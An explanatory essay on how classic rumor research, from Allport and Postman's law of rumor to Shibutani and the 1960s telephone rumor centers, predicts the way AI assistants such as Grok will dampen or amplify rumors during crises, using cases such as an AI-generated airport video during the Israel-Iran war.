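# What the sociology of rumor predicts about AI assistants during crises

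## Rumors, crises and AI assistants: the basics

In June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, hundreds of users of the social platform X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, whether a video of a bombed-out airport was real. The video was AI-generated, but Grok told some users that it likely showed real damage and others that it was likely not authentic, according to MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*.

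An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. When asked about the news, it usually searches the web or a social platform before it answers. After an earthquake or a shooting, people need to know immediately what has happened and whether they are in danger, while the police and newsrooms know little or are not sharing what they know. So people pass on what they have heard, compare it and argue about it. Researchers call the reports that circulate this way rumors. Interest in rumors surged around the Second World War, as Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington recall in Issues in Science and Technology (2023), and theories from that era and the following decades explain when rumors arise and when they die out. Those theories also bear on what to expect when some of the people involved ask AI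 assistants as well as each other.

### What counts as a rumor

In everyday speech a rumor is a story that is probably false, but researchers use the word differently. In *Improvised news*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani (1966) describes rumor as news that a group makes for itself to form a working picture of events in a crisis. Its members propose explanations, discuss them and weigh them, with looser standards of proof than a newsroom would apply. They do this when formal news channels fail them, either because no news arrives or because they distrust the source.

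The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumors more exactly as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation", which arise in unclear or threatening situations and help people understand what is happening or manage the risk. "The Port Jervis dam is about to burst" fits every part of this definition because it states something, passes from person to person, and gives anyone living below the dam a reason to leave. A suspicion that somebody keeps to herself is not a rumor, because it does not circulate.

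The key word in this definition is "unverified", and an unverified claim can be true. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors discussed many explanations of what had destroyed the city, including that the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of gasoline and, correctly, that the bomb drew its energy from the splitting of small particles. DiFonzo and Bordia argue that both were rumors because nobody passing them on had secure evidence. Some rumors come with a warning ("I'm not sure that this is true, but..."), while others are stated as fact. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rapes and killings in New Orleans as true on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later turned out to be unsubstantiated. An AI assistant that relies on established outlets and named officials would have repeated those rumors too.

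Gossip overlaps with rumor but differs from it. Gossip is evaluative talk about individuals, usually about their private lives, and people use it to amuse each other, form bonds and learn what their group expects. It may rest on good evidence, and people seldom treat it as urgent. A report that a named neighbor is the gunman concerns an individual, but it is a rumor because people may respond by locking their doors or going to look for him.

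Most people would now use the terms misinformation and disinformation. In scholarly use, misinformation is false content, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is false or misleading content that someone plants or spreads in order to deceive. Using either word therefore requires a judgment that often nobody can make in the first hours of an event. Spiro and Starbird, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, describe returning to the older word "rumor" for this reason. It leaves truth and intent open, so responders can start work before either is known and avoid losing the public's trust by calling something false that later proves valid. Starbird et al. (2016) made a similar change in crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology in emergencies, when they widened their subject from misinformation to emergent stories that carry some uncertainty.

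### How an assistant answers about an event newer than its training

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it has learned nothing about an explosion that happened this morning. To answer questions about such recent events, according to Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, an assistant has to search the live web, judge sources of uncertain quality, and combine accounts that may conflict without losing the exact details. They gave six commercial assistants multiple-choice questions about fresh BBC reports. With search switched off, accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Guessing among the five options would give 20 percent, so a model without any report of an event can often produce a plausible answer from older knowledge, but it is wrong nearly half the time.

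Errors can start with the question, because the assistant has to turn the user's words, and sometimes a picture, into something it can search for. A question may contain a false premise, an untrue statement built into it such as a wrong name or place. Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they planted such errors. During a crisis the premise is often a rumor. Someone who asks whether the police have caught the second gunman assumes there were two. The assistant can also misread pictures. The fullest account of the airport video is *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a nonpartisan policy group. It says that in some replies Grok described text in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

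The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages or posts to base its answer on. In the first hour, it may find little besides a few eyewitness posts, a police statement confirming an "incident", and a great deal about similar past events. It can then answer questions about the new event using old material. Some of Grok's replies about the airport video attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion Airport on May 4, a real event more than a month earlier.

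Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70 percent of the mistakes in their test to retrieval, meaning that the assistant either found the wrong source or found nothing relevant. When it found the right page, it nearly always extracted the right answer. But their questions came from articles the BBC had already published, so a correct page always existed. In the first minutes after an explosion, there may be no such page. A better search engine cannot fix that, and the best answer the assistant can give is that nobody has confirmed anything yet.

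An assistant has to choose which of its search results to rely on. Twenty posts that all copy one mistaken post can look like twenty independent reports. It is also hard to judge whether an account is official. DFRLab found that Grok described an account named Daily Iran Military as the official account of Iran's military in one reply and as unofficial in another. The account had a blue checkmark, which X once reserved for verified accounts and now gives to paying subscribers. Different assistants also use noticeably different sources for the same event, so two people who check the same claim with different assistants may be checking it against different reports.

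The last step is synthesis, in which the model writes a single answer from several sources. An assistant can make mistakes at this step even when every source is accurate. For example, a second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an alleged Iranian strike. Grok drew on current coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, and concluded in several replies that the footage appeared real. The coverage was factual but incomplete, and did not show where the video came from. Synthesis can also remove hedges (words or phrases such as "unconfirmed" that mark a claim as uncertain), which turns a cautious early report into a flat statement.

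Grok is not the only assistant that makes these mistakes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, recorded both Grok and one of Google's Gemini models accepting a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as a real photograph. These mistakes are not inevitable, though. When a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel, Grok consistently replied that it could not verify this, in more than 170 answers that DFRLab examined. For certain news queries, particularly about breaking events, Google turns off its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and shows a row of news stories instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). More contextual searches related to the same news can still produce a summary.

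### Private chats, public replies and Community Notes

Most conversations with an assistant are private, and the answer does not circulate unless the user passes it on. Since March 2025, users of X have also been able to tag @grok in a reply to any post, and the answer appears in the thread for later readers. A public answer therefore becomes part of the discussion that Shibutani described, alongside other people's claims and objections, while a private answer can affect that discussion only through what the user says in it.

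An AI assistant's mistaken answer to a private question can easily become evidence in a public dispute. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people submitted it to ChatGPT and got the answer that it was fake. The forensics researcher Hany Farid told NPR, in an article republished by MPR News, that accusations against Newsom then spread quickly online, although Farid's team was able to authenticate the photograph.

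Grok's replies on X appear alongside an older correction system, Community Notes. X relies on this system and has no outside fact-checkers (Euronews, 2025). Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. X displays a note under the post only once raters who usually disagree with one another have found it helpful. This guards against partisan corrections, but it takes time and requires someone to have evidence that both sides accept. In a crisis, a post can spread widely before a note appears.

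Notes matter to an assistant because it can retrieve them. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the airport video, and it replied 312 times. Before a note appeared, 31 percent of its replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The earliest screenshot of the note that DFRLab could find dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began to cite the note at 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, though a few replies still called the footage real. This was a single viral fake, so the 31 percent doesn't measure Grok's general reliability, but the timing shows how quickly Grok could use a correction that people had already written.

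### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford runs the largest regular survey on the subject. For the latest edition, Reuters Institute (2026), YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent, and reached 17 percent in the youngest age group, but only 1 percent of respondents called AI their main source of news. Many of the users are checking information, with 42 percent asking follow-up questions about the news, 35 percent asking for the latest news, and 33 percent asking how reliable a source is.

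Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a higher number for the United States. In August 2026, 15 percent of adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while 65 percent said they never do. The trade publication Press Gazette reads the Reuters Institute's data as showing no rise in Britain or the United States, but that survey was earlier than Pew's and asked about the past week rather than general habit. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that, in the same Pew survey, 57 percent of those who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

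The figure is far smaller for breaking news. Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* reports that 1 percent of adults surveyed in December 2025 named AI chatbots, against 36 percent for a preferred news organization, 28 percent for a search engine and 19 percent for social media. This probably understates how many people meet an AI answer during a crisis. Someone who turns first to X may read Grok's replies without asking for them, and someone who turns to a search engine may see an AI summary. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77 percent of American adults now see these summaries at least sometimes. Google's restriction on breaking news must reduce that exposure in the first hours. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) also found that people often use search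 to check whether a story is true.

Surveys of people's usual habits also average over quiet weeks, so they can miss surges in use during a crisis. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X set a usage record on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran, and broke it the next day.

### Dampening, amplifying, and the gap between spread and belief

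Dampening a rumor means getting fewer people to believe or pass on an unfounded claim, and amplifying it means getting more people to do so. Belief and sharing can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people have heard a false report that a dam has burst, and 600 of them believe it. A public refutation persuades 300 of the believers that the report is false, but it also carries the story to another 1,000 people, 100 of whom believe it despite the refutation. The claim has now reached twice as many people, but the number of believers has fallen from 600 to 400. Whether a study finds amplification or dampening can therefore depend on whether it counts posts or surveys people's beliefs.

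People also share things they do not believe. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab compares some AI-generated war images to satirical headlines, which people pass around to signal their views. A reply that exposes such an image as fake may do little to stop it. But a confident denial can stop a true report from spreading, which leaves more people misinformed and could lead to deaths if the report warns of a dam failure.

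The spread of a claim and the accuracy of people's beliefs need separate measurements, and accuracy is harder to define while the facts are still unknown. During an attack, for example, there may be a report at 2 p.m. of a second attacker, and nobody may know whether it is true. The most accurate belief anyone can hold then is that the report exists but hasn't been confirmed. An answer that leaves the reader with that belief is a good one, even if the police confirm the report at 4 p.m.

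## What the classic theories say and what they predict for AI answers

The best-known theory of rumor dates from the Second World War, when stories about hidden losses and draft-dodging minorities were spreading across the United States. In a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that rumors on a subject circulate within a group in proportion to the subject's importance and its ambiguity in the members' lives. Shibutani later gave a rival account, in which rumor is closer to amateur journalism. The two accounts differ on whether talk makes reports worse, which matters for predicting what happens when an AI assistant joins the talk or replaces some of it.

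### The law of rumor

In their 1947 book, Allport and Postman turned the proposal into a formula, which Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* quotes:

*R* ∼ *i* × *a*

*R* is the amount of rumor in circulation, *i* is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and *a* is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign ∼ means "varies with".

Allport and Postman multiplied importance by ambiguity because they thought neither could produce rumor alone. If nobody cares about the subject, or if the evidence is unambiguous, the product is zero. If they had added the two instead, their formula would predict rumors about an important event even after every fact about it was public.

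Multiplying importance by ambiguity also means that clear information reduces rumor most where the stakes are highest. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 10, and a report of a gunman near a school scores 9 for importance among local parents and 8 for ambiguity, giving a product of 72. If the police then publish enough to cut the ambiguity to 2, the product falls to 18. For people in another country, for whom the report's importance is only 1, the same announcement cuts the product from 8 to 2. These scores are invented, and neither quantity has a natural unit. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from Douglas McGregor's 1938 research on how people predict social events, rather than deriving it from measurements of rumors.

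An assistant can hardly change how much an attack matters to the people near it, so under this law it has to curb rumor by reducing ambiguity. Allport and Postman thought ambiguity could arise because communications fail or authentic news is missing, because reports conflict and none is more credible than the others, or because people distrust the official news they get. An assistant that searches the web can help someone who has missed news that exists. It can add to the conflict between reports if it gives different people different answers, as Grok did over the airport video. If the user distrusts the officials it quotes, a better search won't help.

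The 1945 paper includes one rough measurement of how much an official denial can reduce belief in a rumor. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, many Americans believed that the government was hiding the scale of the losses. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent thought so. Three days later, President Roosevelt gave a radio speech denying the rumors. On February 25, the researchers asked a similar group the same question. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech still believed the rumors, against about 44 percent of those who had heard or read it. The speech may have changed fewer minds than this gap suggests, because the students chose whether to listen and those who did may already have trusted Roosevelt more.

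### What retelling does to a report

Allport and Postman also ran experiments on how a report changes as it passes from person to person. They showed an audience a slide of a busy scene, such as a battle or a subway car. Someone described it, in about twenty details, to a person who could not see the screen. That person repeated the description to the next, and so on through six or seven people, all instructed to be as accurate as possible. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, police officials and schoolchildren.

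In the 11 experiments that Allport and Postman charted, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start. They called this levelling. The story shrank until it was short enough to repeat by rote, and the details that interested the tellers or fitted their expectations lasted longest.

Sharpening is the emphasis tellers then place on the details that remain. In retellings, one large figure in a picture became "four" or "several" people, and a stationary train became a moving one. Tellers also added explanations. One person who heard a garbled description of the subway scene inferred that there had been an accident, and later listeners accepted the guess and embellished it.

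In assimilation, tellers bend a story towards what they expect or want. A Red Cross truck loaded with explosives usually turned into one carrying medical supplies. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments with it, the razor ended up in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought this could happen even among tellers who felt no hostility, because the stereotype was so familiar.

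They concluded that rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct. Their experiments are weak support for such a broad claim. They admitted that the setting differed from ordinary life in five ways: an audience was watching, the instructions demanded accuracy, hardly any time passed between hearing and telling, the participants had no personal stake in the story, and nobody could question the previous teller. They argued that the first four differences made the laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors. The ban on questions would have made them less accurate, because it prevented most of what people do when they badly need to know whether something is true.

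Studies outside the laboratory gave mixed results. When Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick planted a rumor about missing examinations in a girls' school, they found no distortion. Theodore Caplow found that many rumors among American soldiers in the Pacific became more accurate as they spread. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist studied the talk after the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found that details accumulated around a central theme. *Rumor* suggests that some of these findings could be reconciled if each item gets shorter while people keep adding new ones.

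### Shibutani's account: news that people make themselves

Shibutani began with the situation rather than the message. People want news most urgently when they have to make a decision, and the urgency fades once they have made it. Rumor arises when people want more news than their usual sources supply, so censorship and a broken telephone line can have the same effect.

A group discussing possible explanations relies on assumptions its members share and settles on the version that seems most plausible. That version can be badly wrong. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance. When they met guerrilla tactics, they explained them by what they had heard about French irregulars in 1870, and they came to believe that Catholic priests were urging civilians to murder them.

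Shibutani argues that how well a group checks reports depends on how excited it is. When excitement is mild, people talk through their existing networks, judge reports critically, and usually settle on an account that is plausible and reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe or a mob, new channels form, and people become less critical. They accept reports that fit the prevailing fear, anger or joy, and act on claims they would normally question. Bored people also pass on rumors for fun, labeling them as rumors and not believing them.

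In Allport and Postman's formula, rumor increases with the importance of the subject. Shibutani adds that intense excitement makes rumors less reliable. If he was right, many people will turn to an assistant when they and everyone around them are least inclined to check its answer.

Both accounts treat a shortage of trusted facts as something that happens to people. The sociologist Donovan (2007) argues in *How Idle is Idle Talk?* that people often create the ambiguity themselves. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and that a lookalike had replaced him. The facts were readily available, and nobody's safety depended on them. Believers and skeptics took opposite sides and held to them, instead of pooling their knowledge as Shibutani's theory would suggest. Debunking only strengthened the rumor's claim of a cover-up. The McCartney rumor was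 a pastime and is a poor model for rumors during a shooting, but similar camps exist during wars and attacks too.

### Why people pass rumors on

DiFonzo and Bordia combine the two traditions. In Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, DiFonzo calls rumor "collective sense making". DiFonzo and Bordia point out that rumor can help even when people cannot escape the threat. For example, a rumor about why a disaster happened may make the event easier to bear.

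Bordia and DiFonzo's later chapter, *Rumors during organizational change* (2013), distinguishes people's motives for passing on a rumor. Some want the facts, some want to please or warn the listener, and some want to protect their own standing or take revenge. These motives help explain why only some rumors are hedged. People who want the facts are more likely to admit that they are unsure and ask whether anyone else has heard the same, while people with other motives may leave out the doubt. A hedge is therefore evidence of how the claim reached the listener, and removing it makes a question from someone seeking the facts sound like a report.

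### How the law has fared in tests

Uncertainty has the clearest experimental support. Schachter and Burdick planted their rumor at the girls' school, then had some of the pupils watch as a girl was suddenly taken out of class without explanation. According to Bordia and DiFonzo, these pupils passed the rumor on at nearly twice the rate of those who had not seen it happen.

Most of the evidence on importance is indirect. In a housing project, a rumor spread that a community worker who wanted to set up a nursery school was a communist. Leon Festinger and colleagues found that 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, against 28 percent of other residents. That fits the law, although parents of small children also tend to know each other. Bordia and DiFonzo asked the staff of an Australian hospital for the latest rumor about its reorganization. Of the 776 who gave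 one, nearly half gave a rumor about how the changes would affect people's jobs.

Later researchers asked whether the formula had left out emotion. In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) gave a rumor to one well-connected member of each of four groups of eight people. Each group had scored either high or low on a standard anxiety questionnaire. The anxious groups passed the rumor on more often, although all four groups rated the topics as about equally important, so importance alone cannot explain the difference. But members of a group influence one another, so this was closer to a comparison of four cases than of 32. The questionnaire also measured how anxious people generally are, which may differ from how they react to an explosion.

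In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) told 24 students to retake an examination orally. To make half of the students anxious, the researchers had them watch a classmate fail while they waited. The rest went over easy sample questions. The anxious students repeated rumors more eagerly and somewhat less accurately, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Students repeated rumors that would increase anxiety as readily as rumors that would reduce it, so they were not simply looking for comfort. Watching a classmate fail may also have made the examination seem more important, so the experiment cannot fully separate anxiety from importance, the law's first factor.

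The psychologist Ralph Rosnow built such findings into a revised theory with four factors: uncertainty, anxiety, belief in the rumor, and how much the outcome matters to the person. Bordia and DiFonzo tested the first two during a downsizing that halved a company division. In each of four surveys, employees who were more uncertain or anxious passed on a larger share of the rumors they had heard. Uncertainty and anxiety peaked just before the company announced the layoffs. Employees who reported hearing more rumors in the first survey were more uncertain and anxious, not calmer, in the second.

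Employees who trusted management passed rumors on when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it passed them on however they felt. Many of the distrustful employees felt betrayed, and Bordia and DiFonzo think revenge was one of their motives. Better information would do little to stop rumors spread for revenge.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied two emergencies, the sudden death of a college student from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Earlier work had mostly compared anxious people with calm ones, but Pezzo and Beckstead compared the rumors each person had heard. In both studies, belief in a rumor strongly affected whether people passed it on, while the anxiety it caused typically had no overall effect. Belief made the most difference for the most frightening rumors. Earlier theorists had expected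 the opposite, that frightened people would stop caring whether a story was plausible.

This finding seems to conflict with Shibutani's view of intense excitement, but both could be right. Fear may make people quicker to believe a claim, and they may still pass on only what they believe. The finding is encouraging for AI assistants because an answer that changes what a frightened person believes should also change what that person passes on.

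The evidence supports the law's two variables better than its formula. Uncertainty increases the spread of rumors, and people mostly hear and discuss rumors about things that affect them. The claim that the two variables multiply is still a conjecture. Shibutani judged that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, and none of these later tests varied importance and ambiguity separately to see whether either has an effect when the other is close to zero. The law also needs to include belief and trust, and probably anxiety. *Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024) presents a framework for judging which rumors are likely to go viral. It keeps Allport and Postman's two variables and adds trust, repetition, novelty, emotion and the chance for people to take part.

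### Prediction 1: questions surge when the stakes are high and official news is thin

Asking an assistant is another way to look for news, so it should follow the same pattern as asking a neighbor. The number of questions should jump when something threatens people and the authorities have told them little. It should fall once they have the facts they need, even if the event is still important and in the headlines. People near the danger should ask more than people far away.

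This is hard to test because big events also get a lot of coverage, which gives people things to ask about. Suppose two cities have similar explosions, and police in the first explain theirs within twenty minutes while police in the second say nothing for three hours. The theory predicts more questions per resident in the second city. If the rates are the same, or if questions mostly arrive after press conferences, assistants are serving interest in the news more than unmet demand for it.

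### Prediction 2: an answer dampens a rumor only if it adds something checkable from a trusted source

An assistant that summarizes unconfirmed posts the user has already read does not reduce the ambiguity. To do that, its answer must contain something new that the user can check, such as a timestamped police statement or a list of closed roads. Bordia and DiFonzo similarly advise managers to have a credible source rebut a false and damaging rumor with clear evidence.

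In the spring of 1954, people in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields and blamed vandals, sand fleas, cosmic rays and finally fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, drivers around Seattle, 145 kilometers away, were finding pits too. The rumor faded quickly after scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories. American Scientist attributes this to high trust in those authorities, with some caution about the accounts from the time.

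The user has to trust both the assistant and the source it cites. An experiment could give some people only a verdict on an unfounded rumor and others the same verdict with a named source and a link. The prediction fails if the verdict alone lowers belief in the rumor just as much, which would mean that people take the assistant's word for it. Even an answer that lowers belief may not change what people do, because some people act on rumors they doubt, just to be safe.

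### Prediction 3: in the first hours, an assistant that always answers repeats rumors and drops their hedges

An assistant that must give a substantive answer before anyone has confirmed anything has to build it from rumors or older events. A short answer also has to leave out most of the material, and words such as "reportedly" are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. The guess about the subway accident suggests that an assistant trying to produce a coherent account may also fill a gap with an explanation that no source gave.

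This argument goes beyond the retelling experiments in two ways. First, Allport and Postman counted the details of pictures but not hedges. One Black participant added a hedge, relaying the description of a Black man in a zoot suit as a man who was "possibly" Black. Second, people lose details because they forget them or don't care about them, whereas a language model has the source text in its input when it writes. Researchers therefore need to measure whether models shorten and distort reports as people do. The prediction would be wrong if early answers included "unconfirmed" about as often as their sources did. It also applies only to assistants that always answer. Grok's repeated statements that it could not verify the claim about General Qaani show that an assistant can decline to confirm one.

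### Prediction 4: people who distrust the source do not ask, or do not accept the answer

Shibutani observed that people who distrust official sources rely on each other for news, and that rumors plague all authoritarian governments. An assistant that mainly quotes officials and large news outlets gives these people the sources they are trying to avoid. Some will never ask it, and others will treat its answer as part of the cover-up, as believers in McCartney's death treated the debunkers.

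If this is right, studies of people who use assistants will overestimate how much the answers would persuade everyone else, because those who ask are already more willing to be persuaded. The groups in which an unfounded rumor is strongest will also be the hardest to reach. However, some people may distrust the government and still trust a chatbot, because they see it as independent or like the company that owns it. If distrustful people ask as often as others and change their minds as much, the prediction is wrong, and assistants can reach people whom official denials cannot.

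### Prediction 5: blanket denial fails because many rumors are true

Training an assistant to reject every claim that no authority has confirmed would probably fail, for two reasons. First, *Rumor* says that denials are usually ineffective because a rumor develops only if people already find it plausible. Second, some rumors are correct. Employees, for example, tend to be good at finding out the truth about their workplace when they want the facts and can get them.

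If three of ten rumors after an attack were true, an assistant that denied all ten would be right about seven. It would also tell people that three real events had not happened, perhaps including the one that most threatened them. Each such mistake makes people less likely to believe later denials, including correct ones. The assistant can avoid this problem by saying that nobody has confirmed the report.

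The windshield case shows that a firm denial can work when the authorities have evidence and the public trusts them, so this prediction concerns only denials made without evidence. The prediction would matter much less if very few crisis rumors turned out to be true, and it would be wrong if users kept trusting an assistant after events had contradicted its denials.

### Prediction 6: private chats hide doubts and corrections from everyone else

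In Shibutani's account, a group improves its picture of events because members challenge details that do not fit. A question such as "Is this true?" helps everyone who reads it, even if nobody answers, because it shows that somebody has doubts. Once most of a group seems to accept a story, members who still doubt it face pressure to conform.

Suppose ten people in a neighborhood chat doubt a report of looters, but eight of them ask an assistant instead of the group. Only two doubts appear in the chat instead of ten. Even if all eight get excellent answers, the other members may become more confident in the report because so few people have questioned it. Public exchanges with Grok on X don't have this problem because other users can see the questions.

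Donovan's research suggests that fewer public challenges might sometimes help. In online discussions of stories about children kidnapped from shopping malls and theme parks, skeptics asked why no newspaper had covered the crimes. Believers answered that the management had paid to keep the crimes quiet, which made the story harder to refute. If the skeptics had kept their doubts private, believers would have had less to respond to. The prediction also fails if people who ask in private go on to post what they learned. A group whose members use assistants would then see more and better corrections than before.

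## Field studies before the internet: earthquake, war and the telephone rumor centers

For decades before people could ask a chatbot, field researchers studied how people in danger sort true reports from false ones. They found that some groups corrected their own rumors while others only embellished them. From 1967, American cities opened telephone lines that residents could call to ask whether a rumor was true, which is much closer to consulting an AI assistant than sorting through rumors in a group is.

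### When groups correct their own rumors

Jamuna Prasad studied rumors after the great Indian earthquake of 1934. According to *Rumor*, he thought that an unexplained change leaves people with a distracting sense of incompleteness, which they try to remove by filling in what is missing. If he was right, "nobody knows yet" can be the most accurate answer available and still leave the person who asked unsatisfied, and that person may then accept the next explanation someone offers.

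Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific helps explain why some rumors became more accurate as they spread. The men were in danger, so they tried to check what they heard, and they stopped repeating details that officials denied. Rumors also travelled along a few well-defined paths, and men who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them. The same report often came around again, which gave people another chance to correct it. Numbers still tended to get distorted.

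The soldiers Caplow studied had officials who would answer their questions and a network stable enough that people remembered who had been wrong. The town that Warren Peterson and Noel Gist studied after the murder of a 15-year-old girl seems to have lacked at least the responsive officials. Suspicion fell on a man who had employed her as a babysitter. People then spread reports about his absence from a party at the time of the crime, his marriage, and facts the police were supposedly withholding. People who think the police are hiding something have little reason to drop a rumor because the police deny it.

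Rumors can also spread outside networks of friends and relatives. A week after the floods of 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled town because of a rumor that a dam was about to break. Most turned first to friends and relatives, but some residents warned anyone they could reach. People warned by a stranger cannot know how often that stranger has been wrong.

Newspapers had already tried to correct rumors during the Second World War, when some ran "rumor clinics". Critics said the clinics helped hearsay reach an even larger audience, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *World War II 'Rumor Clinics' Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. A telephone service mostly avoids that problem because it discusses a rumor only with people who have already heard it, but it can't help anyone who doesn't call.

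### Why cities opened rumor centers

Officials counted 164 riots and other disorders in American cities in the first nine months of 1967. In Detroit alone, 43 people died. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to find the causes, known as the Kerner Commission after its chair, Illinois Governor Otto Kerner. The commission concluded that rumors had "significantly aggravated" the trouble in more than 65 percent of the cases it studied, and it advised cities to set up systems to neutralize them.

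*Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969) recounts how a deputy sheriff in Tampa, Florida, died early in the unrest there, and the wire services immediately reported that rioters had killed him. Reporters learned within 30 minutes that he had died of a heart attack, but by then the city was in turmoil. The false report came from professional news agencies, so anyone who checked it against the news in that half hour would have found it confirmed.

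The 65 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. CityLab (2015) reports it as the share of riots that rumors helped to incite, but the commission wrote "aggravated", which means made worse rather than started. People trade rumors during almost any frightening and unclear event, so rumors would circulate in most riots even if they had no effect. The sociologist Terry Ann Knopf, who wrote a book on the subject, told CityLab that rumors are a symptom of the causes of racial violence rather than a cause. The commission's own list of grievances began with police practices, unemployment and poor housing, and addressing any of these would have cost much more than setting up rumor lines.

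### How Chicago's Rumor Central handled a call

The commission's model was Rumor Central, which a Chicago city agency, the Commission on Human Relations, had opened in 1967. Webb, who worked for the International City Managers' Association, describes its operation largely from the agency's own account. The center's first big test came in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Callers overwhelmed two telephone lines and then five, and delays ran to hours. The agency finally opened ten lines and brought in volunteers from local seminaries. For the three days of the riot, 15 people answered calls around the clock.

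All the lines shared one number, and a call to a busy line moved on to the next. Operators could see a large street map covered with a plastic sheet, on which staff marked sniping in blue, fires in red and closed streets in black. A blackboard listed the incidents and the quiet areas that staff had confirmed. If a caller reported smoke and the board showed a fire at that address, the operator could explain at once what had happened and whether it was under control.

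If the board showed nothing, the operator wrote down the rumor and gave it to a colleague who checked such reports. The agency had stationed one man at police headquarters to monitor calls and another at the fire department, while field workers in the riot areas phoned in what they saw. When staff knew nothing about a block, they used a telephone directory arranged by address to call residents at random and ask whether they could see any trouble. Clerks typed up each new fact and got copies to all the operators within two or three minutes, so callers who reached different operators should have heard the same thing.

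Callers could wait for the result, but according to the agency most were satisfied to hear that somebody was checking. The operator could also take a number and call back once the facts were known. Webb recommends this practice to other cities, and suggests asking callers to ring again if they learn anything new. Because operators could call back, they did not have to choose between guessing and leaving a frightened person without an answer. The center could also call back to correct an answer that had become outdated, although it is unclear how often operators managed this when thousands of people were trying to get through.

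The agency's sample answers also contain a mistake that an AI assistant could easily make. A caller asks whether it is safe to drive to work along Western Avenue, and the operator replies that there is no report of trouble there and adds, "You shouldn't have any problems." The center knew it had no reports, but the reassurance is a prediction, and its reliability depends on how well the center covered Western Avenue. The blackboard distinguished roads that staff had checked and found quiet from roads nobody had called about, and the checked roads were safer to recommend.

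Time's *Rampage & Restraint* reports that Rumor Central added 35 volunteers to a staff of 47 and handled 40,000 calls in five days, or 8,000 a day. Even if all ten lines had been open day and night from the start, calls would have had to average less than two minutes. Either most calls were very short or the total was too high. Many callers asked about events that had not happened, such as the lynching of two nuns or the arrival of the Black Power leader Stokely Carmichael by submarine from Lake Michigan.

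### Detroit's written rules

Detroit opened its own center in March 1968, and its director, Richard Marks, soon gave the staff written instructions for each type of call. Webb reprints a summary:

| Type of call | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Abuse, or advice on running the city | Hang up courteously on abuse; listen to advice without debating it and end the call soon |
| Gossip about someone's private life | Explain what the center is for, and that personal information is no part of it |
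| A question unrelated to racial incidents | Answer if possible, then explain what the center is for |
| A rumor about an organization, such as a police strike | Refer the caller to that organization |
| A vague prediction of trouble | Note everything the caller will tell, then give a standard reply |
| A specific claim about a future event | Share any facts already known; otherwise collect details for the field staff and offer to call back |
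| A claim about a past or current event | Do the same, and where necessary explain that the investigation is continuing and the center knows nothing more yet |

The last two rules are still sound. They distinguish claims that somebody can check from those that nobody can, and they let the operator admit that the center doesn't know. Staff recorded each specific claim and what the investigation found on a card, so that the next operator to hear the claim didn't have to investigate it from scratch.

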